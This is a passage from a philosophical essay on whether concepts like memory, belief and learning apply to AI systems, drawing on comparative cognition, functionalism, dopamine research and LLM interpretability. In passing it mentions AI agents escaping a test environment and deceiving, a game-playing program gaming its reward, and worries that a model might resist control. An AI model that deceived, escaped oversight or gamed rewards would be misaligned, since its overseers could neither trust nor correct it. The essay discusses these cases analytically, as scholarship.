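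Shared descent helps explain behaviour because it is evidence about processes we cannot see. When two closely related species behave alike, their relationship is a reason to expect the same process in both, an argument known as evolutionary parsimony. Figdor holds that how confidently we can infer a capacity in another organism depends on how its species is related to those that have it. Schaumann's inference from the tails of mice to pain relief in people was reasonable partly because mice and people are both mammals. Language models have no such relationship to us, so we have to rely on similar behaviour alone, and training on human text weakens that evidence.

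Figdor comes closest to excluding machines in her 2022 paper, where she discusses functionalism, the theory that something is a memory or a pain because of its role, meaning its causes and effects. Most functionalists think silicon could fill such a role as well as nerve cells. Figdor replies that behaviour evolves together with the bodies that produce it, so the only functionalism consistent with evolution is one that "denies medium-independence". She adds that anyone who attributes cognition to all living things must draw a line, even if a fuzzy one, between biological and artificial cases, "since artificial realizers need not evolve".

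This is a good reason to distrust loose comparisons between distant organisms, but a weaker reason to exclude machines. The pigeon's wing evolved together with its feathers and muscles, yet lift requires neither. When a capacity evolved together with certain materials, we cannot assume that it could exist without them, but their shared evolution does not show that it depends on them.

### Sorting capacities by how they develop

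Homology is likeness between traits due to inheritance from a common ancestor. In *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, Krickel and Goddu propose using homology to decide whether two mental capacities are the same. They complain that the main categories of psychology, such as attention, memory and imagination, still broadly match a list that William James used in 1890, and that researchers inherited the list from intuition. They think biologists do better because they don't classify organs by function. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin have a similar shape and the same purpose but count as different traits, while the flipper and the human arm count as the same trait because both derive from a common ancestor's limb.

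Ancestry alone does not explain how a trait stays the same through such large changes, since every animal has to grow it anew. Krickel and Goddu therefore adopt an idea from James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Günter Wagner, who trace a trait's identity to a "character identity mechanism" in the growing organism. The trait cannot form without this mechanism, and no other mechanism can replace it. For example, when researchers switched off an insect gene called Ultrabithorax, a forewing grew in place of a hindwing. The gene helps determine which kind of wing grows there, while other mechanisms control details such as the wing's pattern.

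For mental capacities, the corresponding mechanism would include learning as well as brain growth. Krickel and Goddu illustrate this with a theory of episodic memory by Arthur Glenberg and Justin Hayes. People remember nothing of their first few years, and monkeys and rodents show a similar gap. The young of all these species cannot move around by themselves at first. Glenberg and Hayes suggest that cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that represents places, become tuned to the surroundings only when the animal moves through them under its own power. On their account, the animal cannot form memories of events in places without this tuning. Krickel and Goddu admit that the account is incomplete and that other capacities probably need the same tuning.

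They do not discuss AI, but their criterion implies that whatever enables a chatbot to use last week's conversation is not episodic memory. They hold that two capacities are the same if and only if the same developmental mechanism produces them. A language model learns by predicting text, and it has no hippocampus and never learns to crawl.

A robot that learned about places by driving around in them would be a harder case. Krickel and Goddu distinguish mechanisms by their parts, by what the parts do and by how they are organised. The robot might have different parts from an infant, but the parts might do the same things and be organised in the same way. Krickel and Goddu concede that the boundaries between mechanisms are somewhat vague and that researchers often draw them according to what they want to explain. But character identity mechanisms are also supposed to be traceable through evolution,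 and the robot's mechanism is not.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago. If octopuses evolved a capacity like one of ours independently, the homology criterion would count it as a different capacity, however similarly the two worked. Anyone who uses homology to exclude chatbots must also accept such divisions across much of comparative cognition.

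Which category is useful also depends on what we want to infer. If we know that a bat's wing is homologous to a human arm, we can predict which bones it contains, but we can't learn from the arm how the bat stays in the air. An aircraft is more useful for that. Krickel and Goddu say they aim to find categories that improve prediction and explanation, and that they take no position on whether these match divisions in nature. By that standard, we should use whichever category predicts best in a given case, whether it is based on homology or includes machines.

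### Terms with a history

Not every objection to psychological language about machines relies on a theory of descent. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, regard many psychological terms as harmless. They think readers are unlikely to confuse the computing and psychological senses of "memory" and "reinforcement", which have separate histories in the two fields, and they consider "learning" and "behavior" broad enough to cover both. They urge caution with what they call rich psychological terms, such as awareness, perception, agency and theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others). A term is rich because of its associations and contested history, so rich terms differ from deep concepts in Shevlin's later sense.

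The word "memory" now seems more likely to mislead than it did in 2019. Nobody was misled when an engineer said that a computer had 16 gigabytes of memory, but a chatbot that brings up a user's allergy in conversation encourages people to understand the word in its psychological sense.

Careless use of rich psychological terms can confuse research, because researchers still dispute whether many of them apply to animals. After forty years of work on theory of mind in chimpanzees, psychologists have standards of evidence that AI researchers may not know about. Shevlin and Halina also warn against assuming that engineers can settle whether the terms apply to their systems by looking inside them. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and psychologists do not agree on what process underlies theory of mind or perception even in adult humans, so engineers with a complete description of a system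 would still not know what to compare it with.

A familiar word can also obscure what is new about a machine's abilities. Shevlin and Halina took their examples from machine vision in 2019, when networks needed far more training pictures than people or animals do and could rarely learn a category from one example. The networks often failed to recognise things in cartoons or slightly altered pictures, but they already did better than people on some tasks, including some in medical imaging. Shevlin and Halina suggested that "perception" might be the wrong word for this mix of strengths and weaknesses, and that machine abilities may need their own terms.

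Newer systems have overcome several of these weaknesses. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, a network trained on about 400 million captioned pictures, recognised objects in sketches and cartoons far better than earlier networks had. Current models that take both pictures and text can often pick up a new category from a single example in the prompt, but only after training on an enormous number of other pictures, so they still need far more data than people do. Deliberately altered pictures have also been harder to guard against. The argument still applies to systems that outperform people, because a word that implies a human method misdescribes any system that uses a different one.

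### The moral weight of the words

Shevlin and Halina also urge care because many rich terms are what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" does. A reader who learns that an artificial agent is "intrinsically motivated" may assume that it has desires, and perhaps even moral responsibility. They feared that such misunderstandings would lead to moral panics and bad laws. In 2019 they could still write that few people in AI would literally attribute beliefs or feelings to machines.

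The question had reached the rules of a commercial product by 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it would address abusive behaviour toward its Claude models. CBS News reported in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) that the rule covers "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" in extreme cases with no discernible purpose. It does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or model testing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn suspected violators, or to suspend or end their access.

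Three weeks before the announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, attacked the thinking behind such measures in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He quotes the statement "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" (a being whose own interests count morally) from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. He calls the reasoning circular because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain, Claude then expresses that uncertainty, and people take this as a sign of an inner life. He also argues that training a model to imitate human traits makes it seem to have a self, and that consciousness probably requires a living body. His main fear is that a model trained to think it may have rights will be impossible to control. After the rule took effect, he said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to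 EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

The charge of circularity is sound, because what Claude writes about its own status is weak evidence when its training covered that subject. But this does not show that Claude lacks an inner life, so Suleyman's statement that AI systems are "internally hollow" needs separate support. Anthropic gives uncertainty as its reason for caution, so it has not made the move that Shevlin and Halina feared, straight from a psychological word to a moral conclusion. Still, the word "cruel" suggests a victim who can suffer, and nobody has established that there is one.

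Suleyman also uses rich psychological terms. He writes that about 1,200 AI agents that broke out of their test environment were able to "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice". Even if he means this as a shallow description, "deceive" makes the incident sound more alarming than "produce false records" would, just as "cruel" makes abuse of a chatbot sound worse than "type insults" would. The advice to take care with such words applies to warnings about AI as well as to pleas on its behalf.

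His claim about living bodies also bears on memory. If Tulving was right that episodic memory requires consciousness, and if consciousness requires life, then no existing AI system has episodic memory. Both premises are disputed, and the argument would not apply to capacities that people can exercise unconsciously.

### Definition or discovery

Figdor uses menopause to show the problem with the human scheme. Biologists once thought that only humans went through menopause, and then found it in killer whales and pilot whales. They could discover this only because their definition of menopause did not mention a human lifespan. She argues that psychologists who define cognitive abilities by their human form have decided in advance that no other species has them.

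One can use this argument against the phylogenetic scheme. If memory requires a place on the tree of life, machines lack it by definition. Millière and Rathkopf objected to definitions based on physical make-up for the same reason.

A defender can reply that every classification needs a starting point, and that it does engineers no harm if a robot arm is by definition not a forelimb. But people do use "memory" to explain what a chatbot does, while nobody uses "forelimb" to explain how a robot picks up a cup. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. Figdor presents her project as an answer to the question of how cognition evolved, whereas a deep psychological explanation concerns the mechanism. A system's ancestry can be good evidence about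 its mechanism, but we need that evidence less where we can examine the mechanism directly.

Figdor thinks that if jays and humans both have episodic memory, it probably evolved separately in each, by convergence. The two memories would then be the same because of something about the ability itself, not because of shared inheritance, and one can ask whether a machine has it too. The answer may still be no, because the relevant features could include biological ones.

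Figdor, who in earlier work defended the literal use of psychological verbs for plants and bacteria, does not claim to have excluded machines. She writes that how the cybernetic and phylogenetic schemes relate is an open question, because nobody knows which biological details, if any, matter to cognition. Phylogenetic cognition might turn out to be a special case of cybernetic cognition, in which case animal and machine memory would be two varieties of one thing. But the schemes may not fit together this way, and Figdor cites Mazviita Chirimuuta's argument that computational models of the brain leave out features of nerve cells that matter for cognition. If that is right, a program could match such a model perfectly and still lack the cognitive capacity being modeled. Figdor thinks it is too early even to conclude that researchers should keep all three schemes.

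## The view that the same concepts can apply to machines

If the biological details of a brain do not matter to memory, a machine could have memory in the same sense as a jay. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the classic argument for this possibility in the 1960s. He argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that hunger, for example, is a particular physical and chemical condition of nerve tissue. An octopus has a very different nervous system from ours. If octopuses and people can both be hungry while their nerve tissue is in different conditions, the theory is false.

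### Mental states as roles

Putnam proposed functionalism instead, and modelled it on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a table. Each entry says what the machine does when it receives a certain input in a certain state, and which state it goes into next. A coin-operated turnstile can be described this way. When it is locked, a push has no effect and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. Anything that follows these rules has the turnstile's two states, whether it is a steel gate or part of a video game.

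The table for a mental state would be much larger and would include the state's effects on other mental states. A jay's memory of a hidden worm would be whatever state arises when the jay hides the worm, persists while it does other things, and guides it back when it is hungry. Nerve cells fill this role in a jay, but the definition doesn't require them.

In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to scientific laws. Coins, banknotes and bank balances have no interesting physical property in common, yet economists can make generalisations about money that hold for all of them. Someone who described every payment atom by atom would miss these generalisations. Fodor thought we would lose the generalisations of psychology in the same way if we tried to replace psychology with neuroscience.

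### What deep learning adds

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that deep neural networks are the most plausible real examples so far of minds made of other materials. For decades, the usual examples were imaginary aliens and androids, or disputed comparisons between species. Linguists explain grammar partly with tree diagrams of how the words in a sentence group together, and researchers have reconstructed such trees from the internal states of language models. The trees seem to play a causal part in the models' grammatical behaviour. McGrath and Russin concede that showing conclusively that a particular network realises a human capacity would take more technical and philosophical work.

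They also reject the conclusion, which many people drew from Fodor, that psychologists can ignore the brain just as programmers can ignore the hardware. In their example, people can play chess with plastic pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand. A piece is a pawn because of its starting position and legal moves, so its material is irrelevant to anyone who already knows the rules. But an observer who had to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape. Psychologists are in the observer's position because they do not know the rules of the mind in advance.

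This reasoning also counts against a well-known 1988 argument by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They held that neural networks could at best implement the rule-based systems psychologists had already proposed, so psychologists had nothing to learn from the networks. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation can be informative. If a language model uses grammatical structure, researchers can find out which operations it uses and whether it had to start with built-in rules or could learn them from text.

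Some philosophers deny that multiple realisation happens. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do, so two species that share a mental state may well share the brain state too. McGrath and Russin answer that this argument cannot work for machines. If we called part of a silicon network a prefrontal cortex because it did the same job, "prefrontal cortex" would name a role, and Putnam thought mental states were roles.

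This means the same concepts can apply to machines, but it is not evidence that any particular system has a mental capacity. Similarly, a coconut can serve as a chess pawn, but this does not show that any particular coconut is one. Functionalism also doesn't specify how detailed a role must be. Baluška and Levin's broad definition of memory covers the chatbot, but a more detailed one might not, and Lawrence Shapiro argues that this choice creates a dilemma for multiple realisation.

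### Figdor's literalism

Before her work on the three conceptual schemes, Carrie Figdor reached a similar view by another route in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Biologists write that fruit flies decide and that neurons anticipate rewards. Figdor's position, literalism, is that they mean these words literally and in the same sense as when they describe people. Bennett and Hacker regard such statements about neurons as nonsense because they break the rules for using the words. Other philosophers treat the words as metaphors or as technical terms for a different property.

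García Rodríguez (2020) reconstructs Figdor's main argument in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, a review of her book. Scientists sometimes find that a quantitative model of a psychological process in people also fits something unexpected. Figdor concludes that the psychological terms then apply to both. She compares this to an ecological model of predators and prey, which scientists first used for sharks and cod and later for land mammals. Nobody thinks the mammals are predators only metaphorically.

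One of her cases is the drift-diffusion model of decisions. Someone who has to judge whether dots on a screen are moving left or right gathers evidence gradually. The model represents the running total as a point that drifts, with random wobbles, towards one of two thresholds, and the person answers when the point reaches either one. In harder tasks the point drifts more slowly, so answers take longer and are more often wrong. DasGupta and colleagues (2014) trained fruit flies to choose the stronger of two smells and found that, as the model predicts, they did worse when the smells were more alike. Flies with a mutation in FoxP, a gene associated with speech disorders in humans, took longer than normal flies to choose, with about the same accuracy.

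Drayson (2020) replies in *Why I am not a Literalist* that one model can fit things of different kinds. Engineers can use equations for liquids to predict road traffic, because density and flow are related in the same way in both, but traffic is not a liquid. Drayson also cites other models of decision-making, in which a person sets a goal, retrieves options from memory and picks a rule for comparing them. These models do not fit flies, which she counts as evidence that flies do not make decisions. Figdor considers such models too human-centred, but Drayson notes that the drift-diffusion model also began as a model of human decisions.

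García Rodríguez objects that the argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove. By Figdor's own account, the fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". The researchers assumed that flies make decisions and asked whether the mutation affected how they do so. A good fit can therefore show which process a decision-maker uses, but not whether something is a decision-maker.

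The traffic example is less damaging to Figdor's view than it looks, because the shared equations support some inferences. An engineer who knows how waves travel through a liquid can predict that a traffic jam will spread backwards along the road, but should not infer that traffic has a liquid's other properties, such as wetness. Similarly, we can use what we know about people to predict how a fly's accuracy will depend on the difficulty of the choice, but not to conclude that the fly weighs its options. We cannot use the equation to settle whether flies "decide" in our sense, because that depends on whether the word implies only gathering evidence or also weighing options. Figdor accepts that scientists could have good reasons to deny that a body of water was deciding, even if the model fitted it.

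### A learning equation in monkeys and programs

Figdor's other main case is temporal difference learning, which gives one small part of psychology something comparable to the lift equation. It began with experiments on how animals learn that a cue, such as a tone, predicts food. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned the results into a method for training computers in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later found a similar pattern in the brain. The central quantity is the reward prediction error:

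δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where

- δ is the error;
- r is the reward that arrives at this step;
- V(s) is the value of the situation the learner was in, meaning the future reward it predicted there;
- V(s′) is the value of the new situation;
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

After each step, the learner corrects its prediction by adding a fraction α of the error to V(s). Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice follows it. Let the juice be worth 1, γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. The value is 0 after the juice, and we can also keep it at 0 before the light, because the learner can't predict when the light will come on.

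At first the light has a value of 0, so the error δ is 0 when the light comes on and 1 when the juice arrives. The learner therefore raises the light's value to 0.5. On the second trial, δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at the light and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the juice, which raises the light's value to 0.75. Over further trials this value approaches 1, and the error moves from the juice to the light.

| | δ at the light | δ when the juice is due | Typical dopamine response |
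|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst at the juice |
| After learning | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | Burst at the light, no change at the juice |
| After learning, juice withheld | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | Burst at the light, dip when the juice was due |

The last column describes midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this match in 1997 from recordings in macaques. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments behaved this way. The match extends to timing. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when a reward comes late, the neurons' activity drops at the usual time and rises when the reward arrives.

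Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food will learn almost nothing about a second cue presented with the tone, because the food is no surprise and δ is close to zero. Psychologists call this blocking. Steinberg and colleagues ran a blocking experiment in which they used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

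There is also evidence about how the brain does the subtraction. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated cells in the mouse nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine and influences the neurons that release it. Dopamine release rose when the stimulation began and fell below its starting level when it ended, roughly as it should if the circuit compares value at one moment with value just before. From the responses of single neurons, they calculated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, meaning that a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. An earlier study of mice doing a task had found 0.56, although another had found about 0.9.

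A program that uses the equation matches these recordings because a programmer put the equation there. Language models are a more interesting comparison because nobody programmed the equation into them. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B in a game of two successive choices, where only the second earned a reward. Llama had to learn by trial and error within its context window. It did better than chance, and a temporal difference model predicted its choices better than a model that considered only immediate rewards.

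The researchers then used a second network to break the model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature rose and fell with the prediction error, with a correlation of 0.58, so the error accounts for about a third of its variation. When they switched this feature off, the model played significantly worse. In a second task, predicting moves on a grid, they found features with correlations of at least 0.75.

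### What the match allows us to infer

Monkeys and temporal difference programs both learn from prediction errors, in the same sense of the phrase. The similarity is at Marr's algorithmic level, so it can support a deep explanation. It also lets us use what we know about one to predict the other. For example, a program that adds up the values of all the cues present will show blocking, as rats do.

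This does not show that the program feels pleasure. The review *Dopamine* distinguishes several functions of reward, including learning, approaching the rewarding thing, and arousing emotions such as pleasure. The equation describes only learning. Someone who gets exactly the dinner she expected can enjoy it very much, even though her prediction error is zero. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson also found that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions still made their normal facial movements in response to sugar. So prediction error is not the same as pleasure, even in animals that have both.

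Even the claim that language models learn needs qualification. In rats, dopamine helps change the connections between nerve cells, and the change outlasts the experiment. Llama's weights stayed fixed throughout the game, so whatever it learned about the rewards lasted only as long as the text stayed in its context window.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) calls some units in language models "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". The activity of the "dopamine neurons" peaked when a model made unexpected progress on a problem and dipped when it made an error. When the researchers switched off the top 1 per cent of "value neurons" in one layer at a time, a model's average score on mathematics problems fell from 75 to 20 per cent. Switching off the same number of random units made almost no difference. The researchers describe these interventions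 as preliminary, partly because the chosen units may just be ones with unusually strong activity. The experiments show that the "dopamine neurons" carry information about errors, but not that the model learns from it, so the evidence does not justify the name.

The equation is also an idealisation, because some dopamine neurons in animals do not behave as it predicts. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues unrelated to reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning about cues. The rats came to associate each cue with the event that followed, but the cue did not gain value as the equation implies. If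 dopamine turns out to have a more general role in learning, simple reward-learning programs will have less in common with animals than they seemed to in 1997.

### Biases against nonhumans

Supporters of applying the same concepts to machines suspect that their critics judge machines by a standard that people would also fail. Cameron Buckner calls one such mistake anthropofabulation, which means using humans as the standard for a capacity while exaggerating how well humans meet it. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, gives an example from research on apes. Some studies compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers through Plexiglas. Researchers could overlook this difference because they assumed that a child's performance did not depend on such support.

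One of Buckner's AI examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It kept circling to collect bonus items and never finished the race. Critics take such behaviour as proof that the program learned to collect reward without understanding the task. Buckner replies that humans are notorious for this too, as when a salesperson games a bonus scheme. He also criticises a proposal that "real" learning requires the ability to demonstrate what one has learned from formal definitions, because by that standard children do not really learn to walk or talk.

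Critics complain that AlphaGo trained on more than 100 million games of Go, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000. Buckner answers that human learning involves more examples than common sense supposes. This is fair for vision, since a child who turns a toy around in her hands sees it from hundreds of angles, but it is hard to believe that such uncounted examples close a 2,000-fold gap in Go.

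Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two forms of anthropocentric bias. They call the first "auxiliary oversight", which means overlooking a side obstacle that made a system fail at something it has the capacity to do. For example, a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next one. A model that must answer a long calculation immediately may get it wrong, and then get it right when it can write out the steps. The wrong answer alone would be poor evidence that the model cannot do the calculation.

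The second form, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a system has a capacity merely because it works differently from a human. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had learned to add numbers on a cycle of 113, much as we add hours on a clock. It represented each number as an angle and combined the angles with trigonometry. Children don't add this way, but the method also worked for pairs of numbers outside the training data, so it would be odd to deny that the network could add. We can still deny that a lookup table can add, because it fails on new pairs, and this test doesn't require a human method.

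Both ideas concern what a system can do. A deep psychological explanation also requires the system to do it by the same kind of process. It is therefore not necessarily chauvinism to point out that the network does not add the way children do. That difference would be a good reason not to explain the network's mistakes by a child's habit of forgetting to carry the 1.

### "It just predicts the next word"

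Many people rule out psychological explanations of language models from the start because they think a system that just predicts the next word cannot reason or remember. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact", but adds that it is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen.

One reply to the objection that language models just predict words is that the same system has true descriptions at several levels. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that one could equally say a language model just multiplies numbers. They think we call it a word predictor because engineers adjusted the arithmetic until it predicted words well. But engineers then adjust it further until it gives answers that people find helpful, so by the same reasoning it is also a question answerer. They compare Play-Doh,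 which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers redesigned it for children. By contrast, they think WD-40 is still a product for displacing water, even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never changed it for that purpose.

They also argue that saying a model "just" predicts the next word leaves out useful explanations. If one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict the next word, but this does not explain why only the first can tell us who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. A critic could correctly answer that they trained on different texts, but that does not explain what each model retained from its texts and how it uses it, which is what a psychological explanation is meant to provide.

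A different reply is that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out that one could as easily dismiss people as "just next-child producers", since evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and yet it produced brains that can plan and remember. They add that some leading theories of the human brain also give it a simple predictive objective.

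A model that predicts single words as well as possible must also get the patterns in longer passages right. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a test can tell a model's longer passages from real text, the model's next-word predictions can be improved. When engineers connect a model to other software, its predictions can also be actions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which answers questions about genetics by writing requests to scientific databases. It scored 0.83 on a test where language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

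These replies defeat the argument that a word predictor cannot have psychological capacities, but they do not show that it has any. We can call a language model an adviser because its makers trained it to advise, and still mean this only as a shallow description. The theorem about longer passages concerns the text a model produces, and two very different processes could produce the same text. The comparison with evolution does not show that models have psychological capacities either, because bacteria are also next-child producers, and most people doubt that bacteria plan. Hussain and colleagues say that they offer no positive argument that language models have cognition. Such an argument would need evidence like that from the Othello network or the reward game, where altering an internal state that seemed to play the right role changed what the model did.

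## The view that AI systems support only shallow psychological description

A robot in a care home goes to a drawer to fetch a patient's pills, but someone has moved them. Most of us would say that the robot went to the drawer because it believed the pills were there. Attributing this belief to the robot helps us predict that it will send a nurse to the same drawer if she asks where the pills are. We can explain and predict its behavior this way without knowing whether it contains anything like the beliefs of a person or a dog.

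On the third view, psychological words can, for now, describe AI systems only in this shallow way. Its supporters disagree about whether statements like "the robot believes the pills are in the drawer" are true. Some treat them as a useful fiction. Others think they can be literally true, because having a belief requires only the right pattern of behaviour, perhaps together with the right feelings.

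### Imagery, nausea and belief

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin uses the example of aphantasia to explain the difference between deep and shallow concepts. People with this condition, about 4 per cent of the population by some estimates, report little or no mental imagery. Psychologists often study imagery by asking people whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Most people say they solve the task by turning one of the objects in their mind's eye. People with aphantasia can also solve it, more slowly but more accurately than others.

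We say that people with aphantasia do imagery tasks without mental imagery. If "mental imagery" just meant the ability to do these tasks, we would say instead that they have an unusual kind of imagery. Shevlin concludes that the concept includes a condition on the mechanism, roughly that the person uses the brain's visual circuits without input from the eyes. Brain research fits this, since people with aphantasia use visual networks less during imagery tasks.

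One could object that they lack imagery simply because they don't consciously experience it. Shevlin replies that unconscious imagery would then be a contradiction in terms, even though philosophers seriously debate whether it exists. But this debate shows only that the meaning of "imagery" is unsettled, so the example supports his point less firmly than he suggests.

Nausea is a clearer case of a deep concept. The word refers to a particular bodily function, so a machine would not feel sick just because it avoided whatever had damaged it. Shevlin also counts pain and emotion as deep, and doubts that a language model could have them without closely reproducing the relevant parts of human biology. Boredom is shallower, because we can describe it as having less stimulation than one prefers.

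We attribute beliefs to people based on what they do over time. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong. We might take this back if we learned that she was only trying to impress someone, but hardly if we learned something surprising about her nerve cells. Shevlin also imagines aliens with an advanced civilisation but no hunger, pain or emotions like ours. We could describe them without most of our psychological words, but we could barely make sense of their actions without supposing that they believed and wanted things.

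Shevlin therefore suggests that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He does not claim that they have beliefs in the same sense as people. He compares the search for a shared category to the study of vision. The light-sensitive cells of vertebrates and those of insects respond to light with opposite electrical changes. Someone who studies only vertebrates could include the vertebrate mechanism in the definition of vision, but someone who studies all animals needs a broader definition. Belief might have a broader definition too, though Shevlin accepts that the search for one may fail.

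A broad definition may also count too many systems as having beliefs and desires. We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win, yet few people think it has desires. Shevlin replies that its "beliefs" concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost every subject people write about and can combine to produce new conclusions. He would also replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system has beliefs with several scales, such as how far a belief responds to evidence, how freely it combines with others and how much emotion it carries. Human beliefs vary in these ways. Patients with Capgras delusion, for example, are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they don't work out who did it or why.

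### Superficial beliefs

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends the more general thesis that what someone believes depends entirely on superficial facts. On this view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to have certain dispositions, or tendencies to do or feel something in the right circumstances, such as calling them hideous if asked, refusing to wear them, feeling revolted at the sight of them and thinking less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Beliefs are like personality traits in this respect. An extravert is someone who tends to act and feel as extraverts do, regardless of what in the brain causes this.

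His main argument is that this shallow concept of belief is the one we need. Suppose that Trina and Jordan act and feel exactly alike about dungarees, but Jordan's mind has a different inner architecture. If we insisted that only Trina "believes" dungarees are hideous and that Jordan "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a word for what they have in common. We would use that word for most purposes, since we care about people's beliefs mainly because we care what they will do, feel and infer.

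Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the superficial facts, so a robot without consciousness could at best be an in-between case of a believer. Since we may not find out which machines are conscious, he proposes the term "belief*" for the same pattern without the experiences. A language model believes* something if it

- consistently says so when asked;
- often relies on it in answering related questions;
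- rarely denies it or professes ignorance;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter;
- sticks to it until new evidence comes along.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The reply gave iron at the start and cobalt at the end, so he denied that the model had what he calls a belief* about the answer. He thought models of the time might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models are much more reliable about such facts, so they probably have many more beliefs*. He expects people will eventually drop the asterisk and just say "belief".

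An explanation of this kind can still use the word "because". Schwitzgebel points out that we say a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. We learn from this that the glass did not need a hard blow to break, but not what made it fragile. Similarly, "The robot went to the drawer because it believed* the pills were there" gives us information about the robot's dispositions without explaining what produces them.

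In *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, Curry (2023) tries to reconcile superficial and deep theories of belief by arguing that they describe two different things that share a name. "Attitudes of belief" are the patterns of dispositions that ordinary people attribute to each other and to their pets. "Cognitive states of belief" are inner parts of a mind that some scientists posit as causes of behaviour. Curry's cats meow at half past seven, although he feeds them at nine, and he says that they believe it is dinner time. He is confident that they have the attitude, but recommends agnosticism about whether they also have the cognitive state.

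We can be wrong about attitudes too. The piping plover, a small shorebird, draws predators away from its nest by dragging a wing as if it were broken. The bird seems to believe that this will protect its young, but Curry reports that plovers do it when a predator approaches even if the nest has no eggs or chicks, so they lack some of the dispositions that such a belief would involve.

Curry writes about animals, but his distinction would let us say that a chatbot has the attitude of believing that Paris is the capital of France while remaining agnostic about its cognitive states. He also allows that a cat could share an inner state with us but lack other abilities we require of a believer. So evidence for the attitude is not automatically evidence for the cognitive state, or vice versa.

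In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend what they call modest inflationism. They think the widespread habit of attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models gives us some reason to accept these attributions, because such states are "metaphysically undemanding". They are more cautious about metaphysically demanding states such as consciousness. The habit could still turn out to be mistaken, as the habit of calling kelp a plant did when biologists found that it isn't one.

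Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a good undemanding definition of belief picks out a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. Their example is "F-belief", named after Jerry Fodor, which is an inner state that represents something as being the case and has the effects we expect a belief to have. This answers the objection that the shallow view is trivial because language models would obviously have beliefs if we defined belief undemandingly enough. But the view then depends on a claim about what is inside the system. To show that a chatbot has F-beliefs, we would have to find such states in it, not just record its answers.

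### What "deep" means to each of them

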